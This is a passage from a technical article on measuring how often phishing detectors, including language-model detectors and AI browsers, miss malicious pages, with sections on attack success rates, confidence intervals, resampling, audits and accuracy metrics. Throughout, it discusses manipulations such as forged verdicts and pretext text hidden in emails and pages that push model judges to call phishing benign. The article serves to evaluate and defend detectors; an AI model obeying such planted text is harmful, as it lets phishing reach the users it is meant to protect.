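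This instability inflates the ASR because researchers calculate it only on samples the detector flagged in the clean run. Suppose a detector always flags 50 of 100 phishing emails, never flags 30, and flags each of the other 20 half the time. In the clean run it flags 60 emails, including ten of the uncertain ones. The tester then adds text that has no effect and runs the detector again. It misses about five of those ten uncertain emails by chance, so the tester records an ASR of 5 in 60, or about 8%.

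The detector also flags about five of the uncertain emails that it missed in the clean run, so the number of misses stays at 40. Those five count towards r, which is 5 in 40, or 12.5%, but not towards the ASR, which covers only emails that the detector flagged in the clean run. With both values the formula gives the correct FNR of 40%, but with r set to zero it gives 45%. Setting r to zero therefore overstates the FNR of an unstable detector even when the added text doesn't make the emails look more suspicious.

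GPT-6 Astra changed its verdict in 16 of 400 comparisons of repeated emails, or 4%. The comparisons include both phishing and legitimate emails, but it flagged none of the legitimate ones in the clean run, so most of the changes probably involved phishing emails. In the extreme case, all 16 were emails that it first flagged and then missed. That would be 16 of 128 comparisons, and instability alone would produce an ASR of about 12%. This can't explain its 33% for the combined forgery, but it could explain much of its 14% for a simpler forged verdict placed one level down in the data.

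The tester can treat the repeated clean run from step 3 as an attack and calculate its ASR as usual, over the emails flagged in the first run. The result is the ASR that an attack with no effect would get on these emails with this detector, so a real attack has to score clearly higher. A further control would add harmless text of the same length as the forged claim, to show whether the claim itself matters or any extra text has the same effect.

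### Confidence intervals and results of zero

A different set of 100 emails would have given somewhat different rates. The tester can express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated from the sample by a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. For GPT-6 Astra's ASR of 21 in 64, the standard Wilson method gives an interval of 23% to 45%. If 57 of 100 emails got through in total, the interval for the FNR is 47% to 66%. For Llama Guard 3, with 80 of 100, it is 71% to 87%.

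These intervals account for chance in which emails were selected, but not for an unrepresentative sample. The emails came from a public collection, so some may have been in the models' training data, and new phishing campaigns may look quite different from these.

An attack that fails on all 100 samples may still have a true success rate above zero. If that rate were p, the chance of seeing no successes would be (1 − p)^100. This chance is 5% when p is about 3%, so the tester can rule out rates above about 3% with 95% confidence, but not a rate of 1% or 2%. A common shortcut for this one-sided bound is to divide three by the number of samples. The upper end of the usual two-sided interval is slightly higher, at just under 4%.

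*Same Attack, Different Judge* gives such results an interval of [0, 0], as if the rate were certainly zero. The researchers used a percentile bootstrap, which draws thousands of new samples from the observed results, with replacement, and takes the middle 95% of the rates in them. If every observed result is a failure, every new sample contains only failures, and the interval has no width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that the textbook interval based on the normal distribution also has no width when the observed rate is 0% or 100%. In their simulations with 100 samples, that interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time instead of 95%. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one, both of which keep a sensible width at zero.

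The upper bound on the ASR also depends on how many phishing emails were flagged in the clean run. JEV flagged only 62 of the 100, so although the "training example" sentence got none of those 62 past it, the upper bound for that sentence is nearly 5%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that ruling out an attack success rate of 1% takes 299 tests without a single success. By the same calculation, ruling out 0.1% takes about 3,000. Kaur, who works for a security company, also notes that a failed attack is informative only if it would probably have succeeded against a weak detector, so a hundred failures of an attack that hardly ever works are little evidence of how good the detector is.

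The same limits apply to false alarms. GPT-6 Astra raised none on the 100 legitimate emails, which is compatible with a true FPR of up to 3%. Koide and colleagues used 250 legitimate websites, so GPT-5's false positive rates under their three prompts correspond to four, two and three sites. Differences of one or two sites are too small to show that one prompt causes fewer false alarms than another.

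Comparing the clean and attacked runs sample by sample gives more information than comparing separate intervals for their FNRs. A forged spam check got about six of JEV's 62 flagged emails through. With r at zero, this raises JEV's FNR from 38% to 44%, and the intervals for those two rates overlap almost completely. But JEV never changed its verdict on an unaltered email, so these changes would be fairly good evidence that the forgery works if it didn't also make JEV flag emails it had previously missed. The size of the effect would remain uncertain.

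### Why 2,000 files are not 2,000 pages

All these intervals assume that the samples are independent, but those in the main test by Koide and colleagues are not. Its 2,000 files are ten imitation login pages, each combined with 25 messages in eight locations. A message that fools GPT-5 on the Amazon page will probably also fool it on the Microsoft page, so the second file adds little information. In the extreme case, where each message either always works or never works, the 2,000 files contain only 25 independent results.

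Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of such repetition in a mathematics test made from question templates. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded a model's score on them. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when all 100 came from only ten templates. Ordinary 95% intervals were equally narrow in both cases, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time.

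Statisticians describe this loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of samples from each source, and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how similar results from the same source are. It is 0 when they are no more alike than results from different sources and 1 when they are identical. Dividing the total number of samples by the design effect gives the number of independent samples that would be equally informative.

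Each message in the phishing test appears in 80 files. Koide and colleagues don't report ρ for the messages, but Qiu's values from two other tests show the possible range. ρ was typically about 0.04 for software tasks from the same code repository and 0.74 for mathematics problems from the same template. With the lower value, the 2,000 files would be worth about 500 independent ones, and GPT-5's ASR of 39.9% under the short prompt would have a margin of error of about 4 points. With the higher value, the files would be worth only 34 independent ones, and the margin would be about 16 points. Treating all the files as independent would give a margin of about 2 points, which is certainly too small because some kinds of message worked much better than others.

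The brand a page imitates is also weakly associated with the outcome (Cramér's V of 0.10 to 0.15), accounting for roughly 1–2% of the variation. But each brand appears in 200 files, and in groups that large even a small correlation reduces how much information each file adds. A rough calculation gives a design effect between 2 and 5, so when accounting for brand alone, the 2,000 files provide about as much information as 400 to 900 independent files.

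### Resampling by template and message

A bootstrap can take the repetition into account if it draws whole templates and whole messages instead of single files. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied this method for data such as film ratings, where each rating belongs to both a customer and a film. For the phishing test, it works as follows:

1. Arrange the results in a grid with ten rows for the templates and 25 columns for the messages. Each cell holds the eight files for that pair, one for each location.
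2. Draw ten templates at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. Draw 25 messages in the same way.
3. Build a new data set from the cells where the chosen rows and columns meet. If the draw includes a template twice and a message three times, each file in their cell counts six times.
4. Calculate the ASR of the new data set.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

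An ordinary bootstrap that draws single files breaks up the groups and treats their shared variation as if it averaged out over all 2,000 files. According to Owen's formula, in this grid it would understate the variance due to templates by a factor of about 200 and the variance due to messages by a factor of about 80. The pigeonhole bootstrap slightly overstates the variance. Mathematicians have proved that no bootstrap is exact for data of this kind. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the method to three or more factors, so a tester could draw the eight locations at random too. That makes sense only if the locations represent a larger set of possible hiding places. If the tester chose them because they are the ones that matter, reporting a rate for each is better.

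Drawing the messages at random estimates how well an average attacker would do with messages of this kind. To estimate the success of an attacker who uses only the best message, the tester should take one message at a time and resample only the templates.

Resampling doesn't fully solve the problem of having only ten templates. When Qiu resampled whole templates in the mathematics test, the 95% intervals captured the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with ten. Ten templates are too few to show how much templates differ in general. An earlier test with more templates can supply an estimate of ρ, and Qiu used such an estimate to widen the ordinary intervals, which then captured the true score close to 95% of the time. Collecting more pages is better still. With 2,000 runs, a tester would learn more about phishing in general from 250 phishing pages in eight versions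 each than from ten pages in 200 versions each.

The smaller test on real phishing sites also used nine altered versions of each page. The 20 versions that got past GPT-5 with the InjectDefuser defence could have come from anywhere between three and 20 of the 25 pages. If they came from three pages, GPT-5 caught every version of the other 22. If they came from 20, an attacker who could try all nine versions of each page would get four fifths of the pages through. The ASR is 8.9% either way, so a report should also give the number of pages on which at least one version succeeded.

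### Testing only pages that every model caught

Every model had flagged all the real phishing pages as phishing, under every prompt, before Koide and colleagues altered them. With such a sample, TPR is 1, so the formula reduces to FNR = ASR, and every model is tested on the same pages.

Leaving out the misses that occur without an attack can make a detector look much better. If the email study had counted only the emails GPT-6 Astra had flagged in the clean run, the false-negative rate under attack would have been 33% instead of 57%. Such a sample also can't be used to estimate r, because it contains no missed pages that the added text could make look suspicious.

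The remaining pages are probably easier than average too. A page stays in the sample only if the weakest combination of model and prompt can recognise it, so pages that only GPT-5 would catch are excluded from GPT-5's own test. These may be the pages on which its verdicts are least certain and easiest to change. There is little direct evidence for this. *Same Attack, Different Judge* tried to compare clear-cut and borderline requests to a chatbot by padding them with harmless text, but the supposedly borderline requests were further from JEV's threshold than the others. Koide and colleagues don't say whether they discarded any pages to arrive at their 25, so the size of the effect in their test is unknown.

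Giving each model its own denominator, as the email study does, keeps more samples but makes the ASRs harder to compare. Suppose one detector flags 50 of 100 phishing pages in the clean run, and an attack gets five of those through. Another flags 90, and the attack gets 18 of those through. The first has the lower ASR, 10% against 20%, but it misses 55 pages in total, while the second misses 28. A detector that catches only the most blatant phishing may have a low ASR because blatant pages are hard to disguise.

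A tester can avoid both problems by keeping every confirmed phishing page in the sample and recording which models flagged each page in the clean run. The FNR over all pages then has the same denominator for every model. To compare how the models respond to the added text, the tester can still calculate the ASR on the pages that every model flagged in the clean run.

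## Estimating false negatives in browsers already in use

In a controlled test, the tester knows which pages are malicious, but a company measuring the FNR of a browser in daily use starts from a log of verdicts in which most pages have no label. Users, site owners and analysts investigate many of the pages that the browser flagged, because a warning gives them a reason to. Hardly anyone investigates the pages it allowed, because there are far too many.

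This leads to verification bias, which occurs when the verdict being tested influences which cases analysts check. Suppose a browser flags 600 malicious pages and lets 400 through, so its FNR is 40%. If analysts check every flagged page but only one in a hundred allowed pages, they will confirm 600 detections and about four misses. They will then calculate an FNR of 4/604, or about 0.7%.

In a field test from September 2023 to January 2024, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh ran their detector, PhishLang, on 42.7 million domains from a public log of new security certificates, and it flagged 25,796 of them. Two reviewers checked a random 2,500 of the flagged sites and confirmed 2,388 as phishing (95.5%). To find misses, the researchers looked up all the domains on VirusTotal and inspected the sites that PhishLang had allowed but at least two of VirusTotal's engines had flagged, confirming 261 misses.

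If the reviewed sample is typical, PhishLang detected about 24,600 phishing sites, and the 261 misses found by the VirusTotal search would mean an FNR of 1%. But the researchers later ran the repaired and retrained detector on the saved data, and it flagged 1,778 more sites. If 95% of these were phishing, the first version had missed about 1,700 sites, and its FNR was at least 6%. The newly flagged sites may well include a higher share of false alarms than the rest, but even if only half were phishing, the FNR would be 3.5%. Both figures omit phishing sites that neither version recognised.

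The 261 misses are more useful for finding causes. Of these sites, 118 were in languages other than English, 82 were behind a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to block automated visitors), 36 used QR codes, and 25 showed nothing harmful until a later page. After the researchers added automatic translation, PhishLang detected 115 of the 118 foreign-language sites.

### Replaying reported phishing addresses

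The quickest way to get labelled phishing pages is to take addresses from public lists such as PhishTank and OpenPhish. The tester opens each address in the browser while the page is still online and counts how many pages load without a warning. The FNR is that count divided by the number of live phishing pages opened.

*LayerX Finds that Perplexity's Comet Browser is Up To 85% More Vulnerable* (Perlov and Warburg, September 2025) describes a test of this kind on 100 recently reported phishing pages. Edge blocked 54% of them (an FNR of 46%), Chrome blocked 47% (FNR 53%), and the AI browser Dia blocked 46% (FNR 54%). Two other AI browsers, Comet and Genspark, blocked 7% each (FNR 93%).

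The test mostly measured blocklists. LayerX found that Chrome and Dia blocked pages mainly because the addresses were on Google's list of unsafe sites. The few pages that Comet and Genspark stopped had faulty connections, and neither browser showed a phishing warning for any of the 100 pages. LayerX recorded whether each page got through, but does not report asking the browsers' AI assistants whether the pages were safe.

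LayerX also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a security extension for these browsers, including Comet and Dia, and reports that its own protection scored 98% on the same task. Its post gives no results for legitimate pages, so a product that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Edge's lead over Chrome is weak evidence that Edge is better at blocking these pages. Edge blocked about 14 pages that Chrome missed, and Chrome blocked about 6 that Edge missed. Two equally good browsers would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The gap between these browsers and Comet is much too large to be chance. LayerX repeated the test in October 2025 with OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, which blocked 5.8% of 103 pages according to the blog AI Shield Daily (2026).

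Independent tests use larger samples. The laboratory AV-Comparatives tested browsers on 1,000 phishing addresses over four rounds in 2025 (*Anti-Phishing Comparative Test*, 2025). At least three vendors, which the report doesn't name, supported the test. Tech News 2025's blog post *Microsoft Edge* (2026) gives the browser scores for the next round, and a NordVPN press release (2026) confirms that round's dates and its 250 phishing addresses. The table shows detection rates.

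| Browser | Jan 2025 | Apr 2025 | Aug 2025 | Nov 2025 | Jan 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox | 70% | 72% | 76% | 74% | 75% |
| Edge | 73% | 71% | 68% | 65% | 70% |
| Chrome | 70% | 63% | 50% | 41% | 72% |
| Opera | 45% | 53% | 72% | 74% | 74% |

With 250 pages, chance can shift the detection rate by about 6 points in either direction, which is too little to explain Chrome's fall to 41% or its recovery two months later. Harder addresses can't fully explain the fall either, because Firefox was tested on the same ones and its rate hardly changed, even though it also uses Google's blocklist. The November report gives no reason for the fall. By January, the November figure understated Chrome's detection rate by 31 points. AV-Comparatives has since published two more rounds, for the second and third quarters of 2026.

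These scores are weak evidence about language-model verdicts. AV-Comparatives' *Anti-Phishing Test Methodology* states that testers leave all settings at their defaults unless a report specifies otherwise. Chrome's default is Standard Protection, which doesn't include the model's scam check. To measure it, a tester has to turn on Enhanced Protection and use pages that trigger the check.

Replaying addresses also favours detectors that have access to the same reports. Somebody has already reported every page on the list, and the browser's maker may subscribe to it. The measured FNR is therefore lower than the true rate for pages that nobody has reported. Cloaking makes the FNR too high, because the tester records a miss even though nothing malicious loaded. To avoid this, the tester can save a screenshot of each page and count only the pages that displayed the phishing content.

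### The 14% figure for Chrome's detector

Saha Roy and Nilizadeh write that Chrome's client-side phishing detector, which runs on the user's own computer, catches only 14% of real phishing. They cite *Deep Dive into Client-Side Anti-Phishing* (Pourmohamad, Wirsz and colleagues, 2024), which studied Chrome versions from 2019 to 2023.

In May 2020, Pourmohamad and colleagues opened 300 phishing sites from PhishTank. Chrome's detector classified 66% of them and flagged 14% of those, or about 9% of all 300. In the formula from the first section, g is 0.66, m is 0.86 and d is zero, so the FNR is 0.34 + 0.66 × 0.86, or 91%.

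The most common known reason for a missing classification was that the model failed to load. In about a ninth of these cases, Chrome couldn't extract the page's features within its half-second limit. The researchers confirmed that an attacker could force this timeout by filling the page with a huge number of elements.

The paper is inconsistent about the date of the 14% figure. It also gives that figure for the last model tested, apparently in April 2023, and a chart of smaller tests, each on 100 new phishing sites, shows a 96% miss rate for May 2020. On either date, the figure describes a small classifier that scored a page's address, structure and wording at least two years before Google added Gemini Nano, so it can't serve as an estimate for Chrome's language model.

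### Auditing allowed pages

A company can have people review and label a random sample of allowed pages. The share labeled malicious, multiplied by the total number of allowed pages, gives the estimated number of misses. Dividing this number by the sum of estimated misses and confirmed detections gives the estimated FNR.

Malicious pages are so rare that estimating the false negative rate from randomly chosen allowed pages takes an enormous sample. Suppose a browser judges 1,000,000 pages, and reviewers confirm 600 detections and find no misses among 2,000 randomly chosen allowed pages. Dividing three by the sample size gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit, so up to 0.15% of the allowed pages, or about 1,500, could still be malicious. The browser could therefore have missed anywhere from none of the malicious pages to 1,500 out of 2,100, a false negative rate of 71%.

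If reviewers found one miss, the estimate would be 500 misses and an FNR of 45%, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 82%, which is too wide to help much. To bring the upper limit down to 10%, they would have to review about 45,000 allowed pages and find no misses. If the FNR really were 10%, they would find three misses on average in that many pages.

Reviewers can find more misses for the same effort by sampling suspicious pages more heavily. Suppose 10,000 of the million allowed pages are on new domains and ask for a password, and 300 of these are phishing. A random sample of 2,000 allowed pages would contain 0.6 of the 300 on average, and more than half the time it would contain none. If the reviewers instead draw 1,000 pages from the suspicious group and 1,000 from the rest, they should find about 30 of the 300.

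They then have to weight the results, because they examined one in ten of the suspicious pages but only one in 990 of the others:

estimated misses = sum over all groups of N × x / n

N is the number of allowed pages in a group, n is the number audited, and x is the number of audited pages found to be malicious. In the example, this gives 10,000 × 30/1,000 + 990,000 × 0/1,000 = 300 misses, and an FNR of 300/900, or 33%. Without the weights, scaling up from 30 misses in 2,000 audited pages to the full million would give 15,000 misses and an FNR of 96%.

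The heavier sampling shows that a few hundred misses exist, but it doesn't lower the upper limit. Finding no misses in a thousand audits of the large group is compatible with nearly 3,000 misses there. If the reviewers found one, it would represent 990 misses and raise the FNR from 33% to 68%.

For this reason, the definition of "suspicious" matters a great deal when attackers manipulate the model. A successful pretext can push a page's score far below the threshold, so if "suspicious" means a score just below it, the manipulated pages would fall into the large, thinly sampled group. The selection should use evidence that the page's text can't change, such as the age of the domain, or treat a mismatch between the source and the screen as suspicious in itself.

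Reviewers also need the page that the user saw. If a server fetches the address later, the phishing content may be gone or hidden by cloaking. Security engineers call this server-side visit detonation, and text/plain's *Cloaking, Detonation, and Client-side Phishing Detection* (2024) describes it as among the most expensive and error-prone parts of an anti-phishing service. Saving a copy of the page at the moment of the verdict solves the problem, but the copy may contain private data, such as the user's emails.

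### Capture–recapture with two detectors

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by tagging and releasing one catch, then making a second. If 80% of the second catch have tags, the first catch probably contained about 80% of all the fish. The same calculation works with two detectors that have judged the same pages, once reviewers have removed the false alarms from both detectors' lists.

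Suppose the first detector has 600 confirmed detections and the second has 500, with 400 pages on both lists. The first detector caught 400 of the second's 500 pages, or 80%. If it caught the same share of all malicious pages, the total is 600/0.8 = 750. The general formula is:

estimated total = (first list × second list) / pages on both lists

The two lists together contain 700 different pages, so the estimated total of 750 includes 50 that both detectors missed. The FNR is therefore 150/750, or 20%, for the first detector and 250/750, or 33%, for the second, calculated without an audit of allowed pages.

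The calculation assumes that a page missed by one detector is no more likely than any other to get past the second. Manipulation can easily break this assumption. Suppose another 250 pages contain a pretext that fools both detectors. They appear on neither list, so 600, 500 and 400 stay the same, and the method still gives a total of 750. The real total is 1,000, so the first detector's FNR is 40% instead of 20%.

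LayerX's results can be used to check the method against a known total. Of the 100 phishing pages, Chrome blocked 47 and Dia blocked 46. They disagreed on about three pages, so they must have both blocked about 45. The formula then gives a total of 47 × 46 / 45, or about 48 phishing pages, and an FNR for Chrome of 2%, when its actual FNR was 53%. The estimate fails because both browsers rely on Google's list, so they miss nearly the same pages.

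Edge apparently doesn't use Google's protection, so it should be a better browser to pair with Chrome. The two browsers gave different verdicts on about 20 pages, which implies that both flagged about 40 and gives an estimated total of 63. Chrome's estimated FNR rises to 25%, which is still less than half the true value because some phishing pages are harder than others for every service to find.

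Both errors make the estimated FNR too low, so the result is best read as a lower limit. Two language models that read the same page text pair poorly because the same hidden sentence can fool both. Pairing a model with victim reports would be better, since text hidden in the page's code doesn't stop a victim from noticing the fraud. With a third source, analysts can estimate how strongly each pair of sources overlaps, but pages that all three miss still don't appear in the data.

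### Waiting for reports and blocklists

Many phishing pages are labeled after the browser has judged them, when a victim reports them or a blocklist adds them. A company can save its browser's verdicts, wait a week or a month, and match them with the later labels. Among the pages later confirmed as malicious, the false negative rate is the share that the browser allowed when the user opened them.

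The timing in that definition affects the FNR. Pourmohamad and colleagues cite earlier research in which 75% of victims reached phishing pages before blocklists covered them. If the company counts a page as detected because the browser blocks it by the end of the week, the FNR looks low even though most victims saw no warning.

Later labels also arrive unevenly. To test how blocklists respond to reports, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh reported every phishing site that the lists didn't yet contain and checked again every ten minutes for up to seven days. Google Safe Browsing listed 51% of the ordinary phishing sites at the start and 84% by the end. For sites that encoded their text to avoid detection, its coverage rose from 28% to 73%. PhishTank's coverage of ordinary sites rose from 15% to 37%. A company that used any of these lists as its only source of labels would never learn about many of its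 misses, even if researchers reported them all.

A page that nobody reports may get no label. In May 2020, Pourmohamad and colleagues put up harmless imitations of phishing sites and reported some of them to Google. Within a week, desktop Chrome's blocklist contained 310 of the 315 reported sites but only one of the 175 unreported ones. By 2023, Chrome's own detector was adding more pages to the list. This helps users, but it reintroduces verification bias, because a page the detector flags is more likely to get a label than one it misses.

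Suppose a browser flags 600 malicious pages and misses 400. If 95% of the flagged pages and 40% of the missed ones get a label within the waiting period, the records will contain 570 detections and 160 misses. The false negative rate will appear to be 22%, when it is actually 40%. Dividing each count by its labelling rate would correct this, but the company usually doesn't know the rate for the pages it missed.

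Waiting longer gives slow labels time to arrive, but it is unclear how long is enough. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found campaigns that stayed online for up to nine months and deceived tens of thousands of people. Waiting can also lead to overcounting misses. If criminals break into an honest website in March, a blocklist may label it malicious, and a correct "benign" verdict from February then looks like a miss. A reviewer can distinguish this case from a real miss by checking a copy of the page saved at the time of the verdict.

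### Planting test pages

The company or an outside researcher can also put harmless imitations of phishing pages on new domains, visit them with an ordinary copy of the browser, and count how many get no warning. Because the testers made the pages, they know the correct label for each one and don't have to wait for someone to be phished. They set the forms to discard whatever a visitor types, and take the pages down after the test.

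Saha Roy and Nilizadeh planted 500 phishing pages modelled on 50 frequently imitated brands. Of these, 100 were ordinary, and the other 400 were split equally among four evasion methods. The researchers recorded how many pages each tool detected on the first visit.

| Tool | Detection rate, first visit | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| PhishLang | 91.4% | 8.6% |
| McAfee WebAdvisor | 45.4% | 54.6% |
| Safe Browsing, Enhanced Protection | 44.2% | 55.8% |
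| Avast Online Security | 38.4% | 61.6% |
| Bitdefender TrafficLight | 35.0% | 65.0% |
| Trend Micro Toolbar | 26.0% | 74.0% |
| Safe Browsing, client-side detector only | 15.4% | 84.6% |

The 15.4% is close to the older 14%, though the counts for the five types of page add up to only 14.4%. After seven days, Enhanced Protection had detected 67.2% of the pages, so its FNR had fallen from 56% to 33%. The test itself may have caused part of that improvement, because the researchers' browsers kept returning to the pages and drawing attention to them.

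PhishLang had an advantage in this comparison because its developers built the planted pages with the same four evasion methods they had tested and repaired it for. The commercial tools lacked signals they normally use. Real phishing addresses circulate in spam and on social media, where security companies can find them, while all visits to the planted pages came from one small network, a limitation Saha Roy and Nilizadeh acknowledge. An unknown domain with no visitors may be harder to detect than an average phishing site, so the FNRs could be too high for real campaigns, though they may be about right for a targeted attack on a few people.

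Planting pages is also the only one of these methods that lets a researcher change one feature and hold the others constant. In April 2023, Pourmohamad and colleagues compared groups of 35 unreported pages under Standard Protection. Within a week, Google's blocklist contained 18 of the pages that showed everyone the same content, one of the pages that used cloaking, and none of the pages that asked visitors to scan a QR code or take another step before showing a login form. Such tests go out of date as attackers change their methods. *PhishTime* (Oest, Safaei and colleagues, 2020) addressed this by continuously searching for new evasion methods in real phishing and then measuring the response to them under controlled conditions.

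Neither of the two planted-page studies tested text aimed at a language model. The Safe Browsing results for Enhanced Protection are probably weak evidence about Gemini, because Google's original model check looked for tech-support scams and the planted pages were built to steal passwords. A researcher could measure the effect of manipulation in a live browser by planting pairs of pages on similar domains, one page with a pretext and one without. Both pages would have to meet the conditions that trigger the model, or the pretext could not affect the result.

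### Correcting for reviewers' mistakes

Auditing, capture–recapture and delayed labels all depend on someone confirming which pages are malicious, and reviewers make mistakes. In the PhishLang field test, two people classified the sites and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, which indicates strong agreement beyond chance. Reviewers who agree can still be wrong, because both may misjudge the same convincing page.

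Rogan and Gladen published a standard correction in 1978, for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It needs two rates. Sensitivity is the share of malicious pages that the reviewer recognises, and specificity is the share of benign pages that the reviewer clears. The malicious pages a reviewer reports are a mixture of real ones and benign pages judged wrongly:

observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

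Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the audit example, reviewers marked 30 of 1,000 suspicious pages (3%) as malicious. If their sensitivity is 90% and their specificity 99%, the true share is 0.02/0.89, or about 2.2%. The 10,000 suspicious pages then contain about 225 misses instead of 300, and the FNR falls from 33% to 27%, assuming the other group contains no misses.

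The correction works badly when malicious pages are very rare. With a specificity of 99%, reviewers would wrongly label about ten of the 1,000 pages from the larger group as malicious. Each has a weight of 990, so together they would add nearly 10,000 nonexistent misses to the estimate. The formula removes these only if the company knows the specificity almost exactly. Having a second person recheck every apparent miss is safer and takes little time, because there are so few.

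A company with millions of pages to audit may want a language model to review them. The formula can correct for the model's ordinary mistakes, but only if the model is as sensitive on the audited pages as on the pages used to measure its sensitivity. Manipulation violates this condition, because the browser has already allowed the audited pages, and some of them got through by fooling a similar model.

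Suppose a browser detects 600 malicious pages and misses 400, of which 250 contain a pretext. An AI reviewer that checks all the allowed pages recognises 90% of ordinary phishing but only 10% of the pages with a pretext. Assume it never flags a benign page. It finds 135 of the 150 ordinary misses and 25 of the 250 with a pretext, or 160 in total. The company measured the reviewer's sensitivity on ordinary phishing, so it divides 160 by 0.9 and estimates 178 misses. Its corrected FNR is 178/778, or 23%, while the true rate is 40%.

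The reviewer's real sensitivity on the missed pages was 160/400, or 40%, and the formula would have given the right answer with that value. But the company can't calculate it without knowing how many misses the reviewer overlooked. A larger sample doesn't help, since the reviewer makes the same mistake on every page with the pretext. Choosing a model from another company may not help much either, because pretexting worked on all four models Koide and colleagues tested, each from a different developer.

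Planted pages with known manipulations can show how far the AI reviewer's sensitivity drops, but only for manipulations the tester has thought of. For the others, the company needs people to review a random sample of the pages both the browser and the AI reviewer allowed. These people should see the page as the user saw it and its real domain, but not the AI reviewer's explanation, which may repeat the attacker's story.

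## Why a single accuracy figure is not enough, and what to report

Suppose a browser judges 1,000,000 pages, 1,000 of them malicious, and wrongly flags 0.1% of the benign ones. The table shows its results at an FNR of 10% and at 57%, the rate calculated earlier for GPT-6 Astra on phishing emails under attack. The last column is for a program that calls every page benign.

| | FNR 10% | FNR 57% | Everything "benign" |
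|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious pages missed | 100 | 570 | 1,000 |
| False alarms | 999 | 999 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 99.89% | 99.84% | 99.90% |
| Precision | 47% | 30% | undefined |

The attack gets another 470 malicious pages through, but accuracy falls by only 0.05 points. The program that does nothing has the highest accuracy because it raises no false alarms. Accuracy weights the two error rates by prevalence:

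accuracy = 1 − prevalence × FNR − (1 − prevalence) × FPR

Missing every malicious page lowers a detector's accuracy by 0.1 percentage points if 0.1% of the test pages are malicious, and by 50 points if half are. A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little without the share of malicious pages in the vendor's test set.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar effect in a test on Android apps. A detector trained on 10,000 benign apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese app stores reached 99.4% accuracy with an FNR of 3.6%. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, accuracy fell only to 98.0%, but the FNR rose to 15.4%. The first detector had partly learned to recognise the store, since a Google Play address was one of its five strongest signs of a benign app. Arp and colleagues also reviewed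 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures.

### Precision and the meaning of a missing warning

Precision is the share of flagged pages that are malicious. It depends on the detection rate, the FPR and the prevalence:

precision = (detection rate × prevalence) / (detection rate × prevalence + FPR × (1 − prevalence))

In the example, the browser has an FNR of 10% and wrongly flags only one benign page in a thousand. It still flags 999 benign pages and 900 malicious ones, so more than half of its warnings are wrong.

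Overlooking this is called the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) applied the argument to software that searches computer logs for intrusions. He assumed a million log entries a day, 20 of them from intrusions. Even if the software detected every intrusion, it would need an FPR of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the person on duty to stop paying attention.

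In *PhreshPhish*, Dalton, Pargi and colleagues (2025) measured how the precision of phishing detectors changes with the share of phishing pages in the test set. They set each detector's threshold so that it caught 90% of the phishing pages. Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision was 94% when 24% of the pages were phishing and 7% when 0.1% were. The precision of the best detector, a smaller model trained on phishing pages, fell from 97% to 16%. Dalton and colleagues attribute most of the strong results published in this field to test sets with unrealistically many phishing pages. They cite ChatPhishDetector as an example, because its developers used a test set that was half phishing.

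Axelsson also described the reverse case, in which the absence of an alarm looks reassuring however bad the detector is. In the browser example, 99.99% of the pages without a warning are benign at an FNR of 10%, and 99.94% at an FNR of 57%. A vendor could truthfully advertise either number. But malicious pages are much more common among the links in unexpected messages that people ask an assistant about. If half of such links are malicious, a page without a warning is malicious 9% of the time at an FNR of 10% and 36% of the time at an FNR of 57%.

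### Balanced accuracy, F1 and other substitutes

Researchers have several alternatives to accuracy. These are the values for the same example:

| | FNR 10% | FNR 57% | Everything "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 95% | 71% | 50% |
| F1 | 62% | 35% | 0% |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.65 | 0.36 | 0 by convention |

All three reveal the attack and put the useless program last, but each has drawbacks.

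Balanced accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of benign pages that the detector lets through. *CredLeakBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents enter passwords on phishing sites, includes it among its measures. Balanced accuracy doesn't change with prevalence, but using it in this example means treating one missed page as equal to 999 false alarms, whereas plain accuracy gives the two errors equal weight. A detector with an FNR of 5% and an FPR of 5.1% would have the same balanced accuracy as the one in the first column, but would raise about 51,000 false alarms instead of 999.

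F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, so it is low if either is low. Because it includes precision, it changes with prevalence. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested how well models find instructions planted in web pages, a different task from recognising phishing. Half of the test pages contained such instructions. On HTML, GPT-5.5 had a higher F1 than Claude Opus 5.5 (89% against 87%), but it wrongly flagged 21% of the harmless pages, while Opus flagged only 4%. If only one page in 1,000 contained planted instructions, the same error rates would give an F1 of about 1% for GPT-5.5 and 4% for Opus, which reverses the ranking. The F1 of the paper's own detector, the best in the test, would fall from 98% to about 13%.

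The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between the verdicts and the true labels. It is 1 for a perfect detector and about 0 for one that guesses:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

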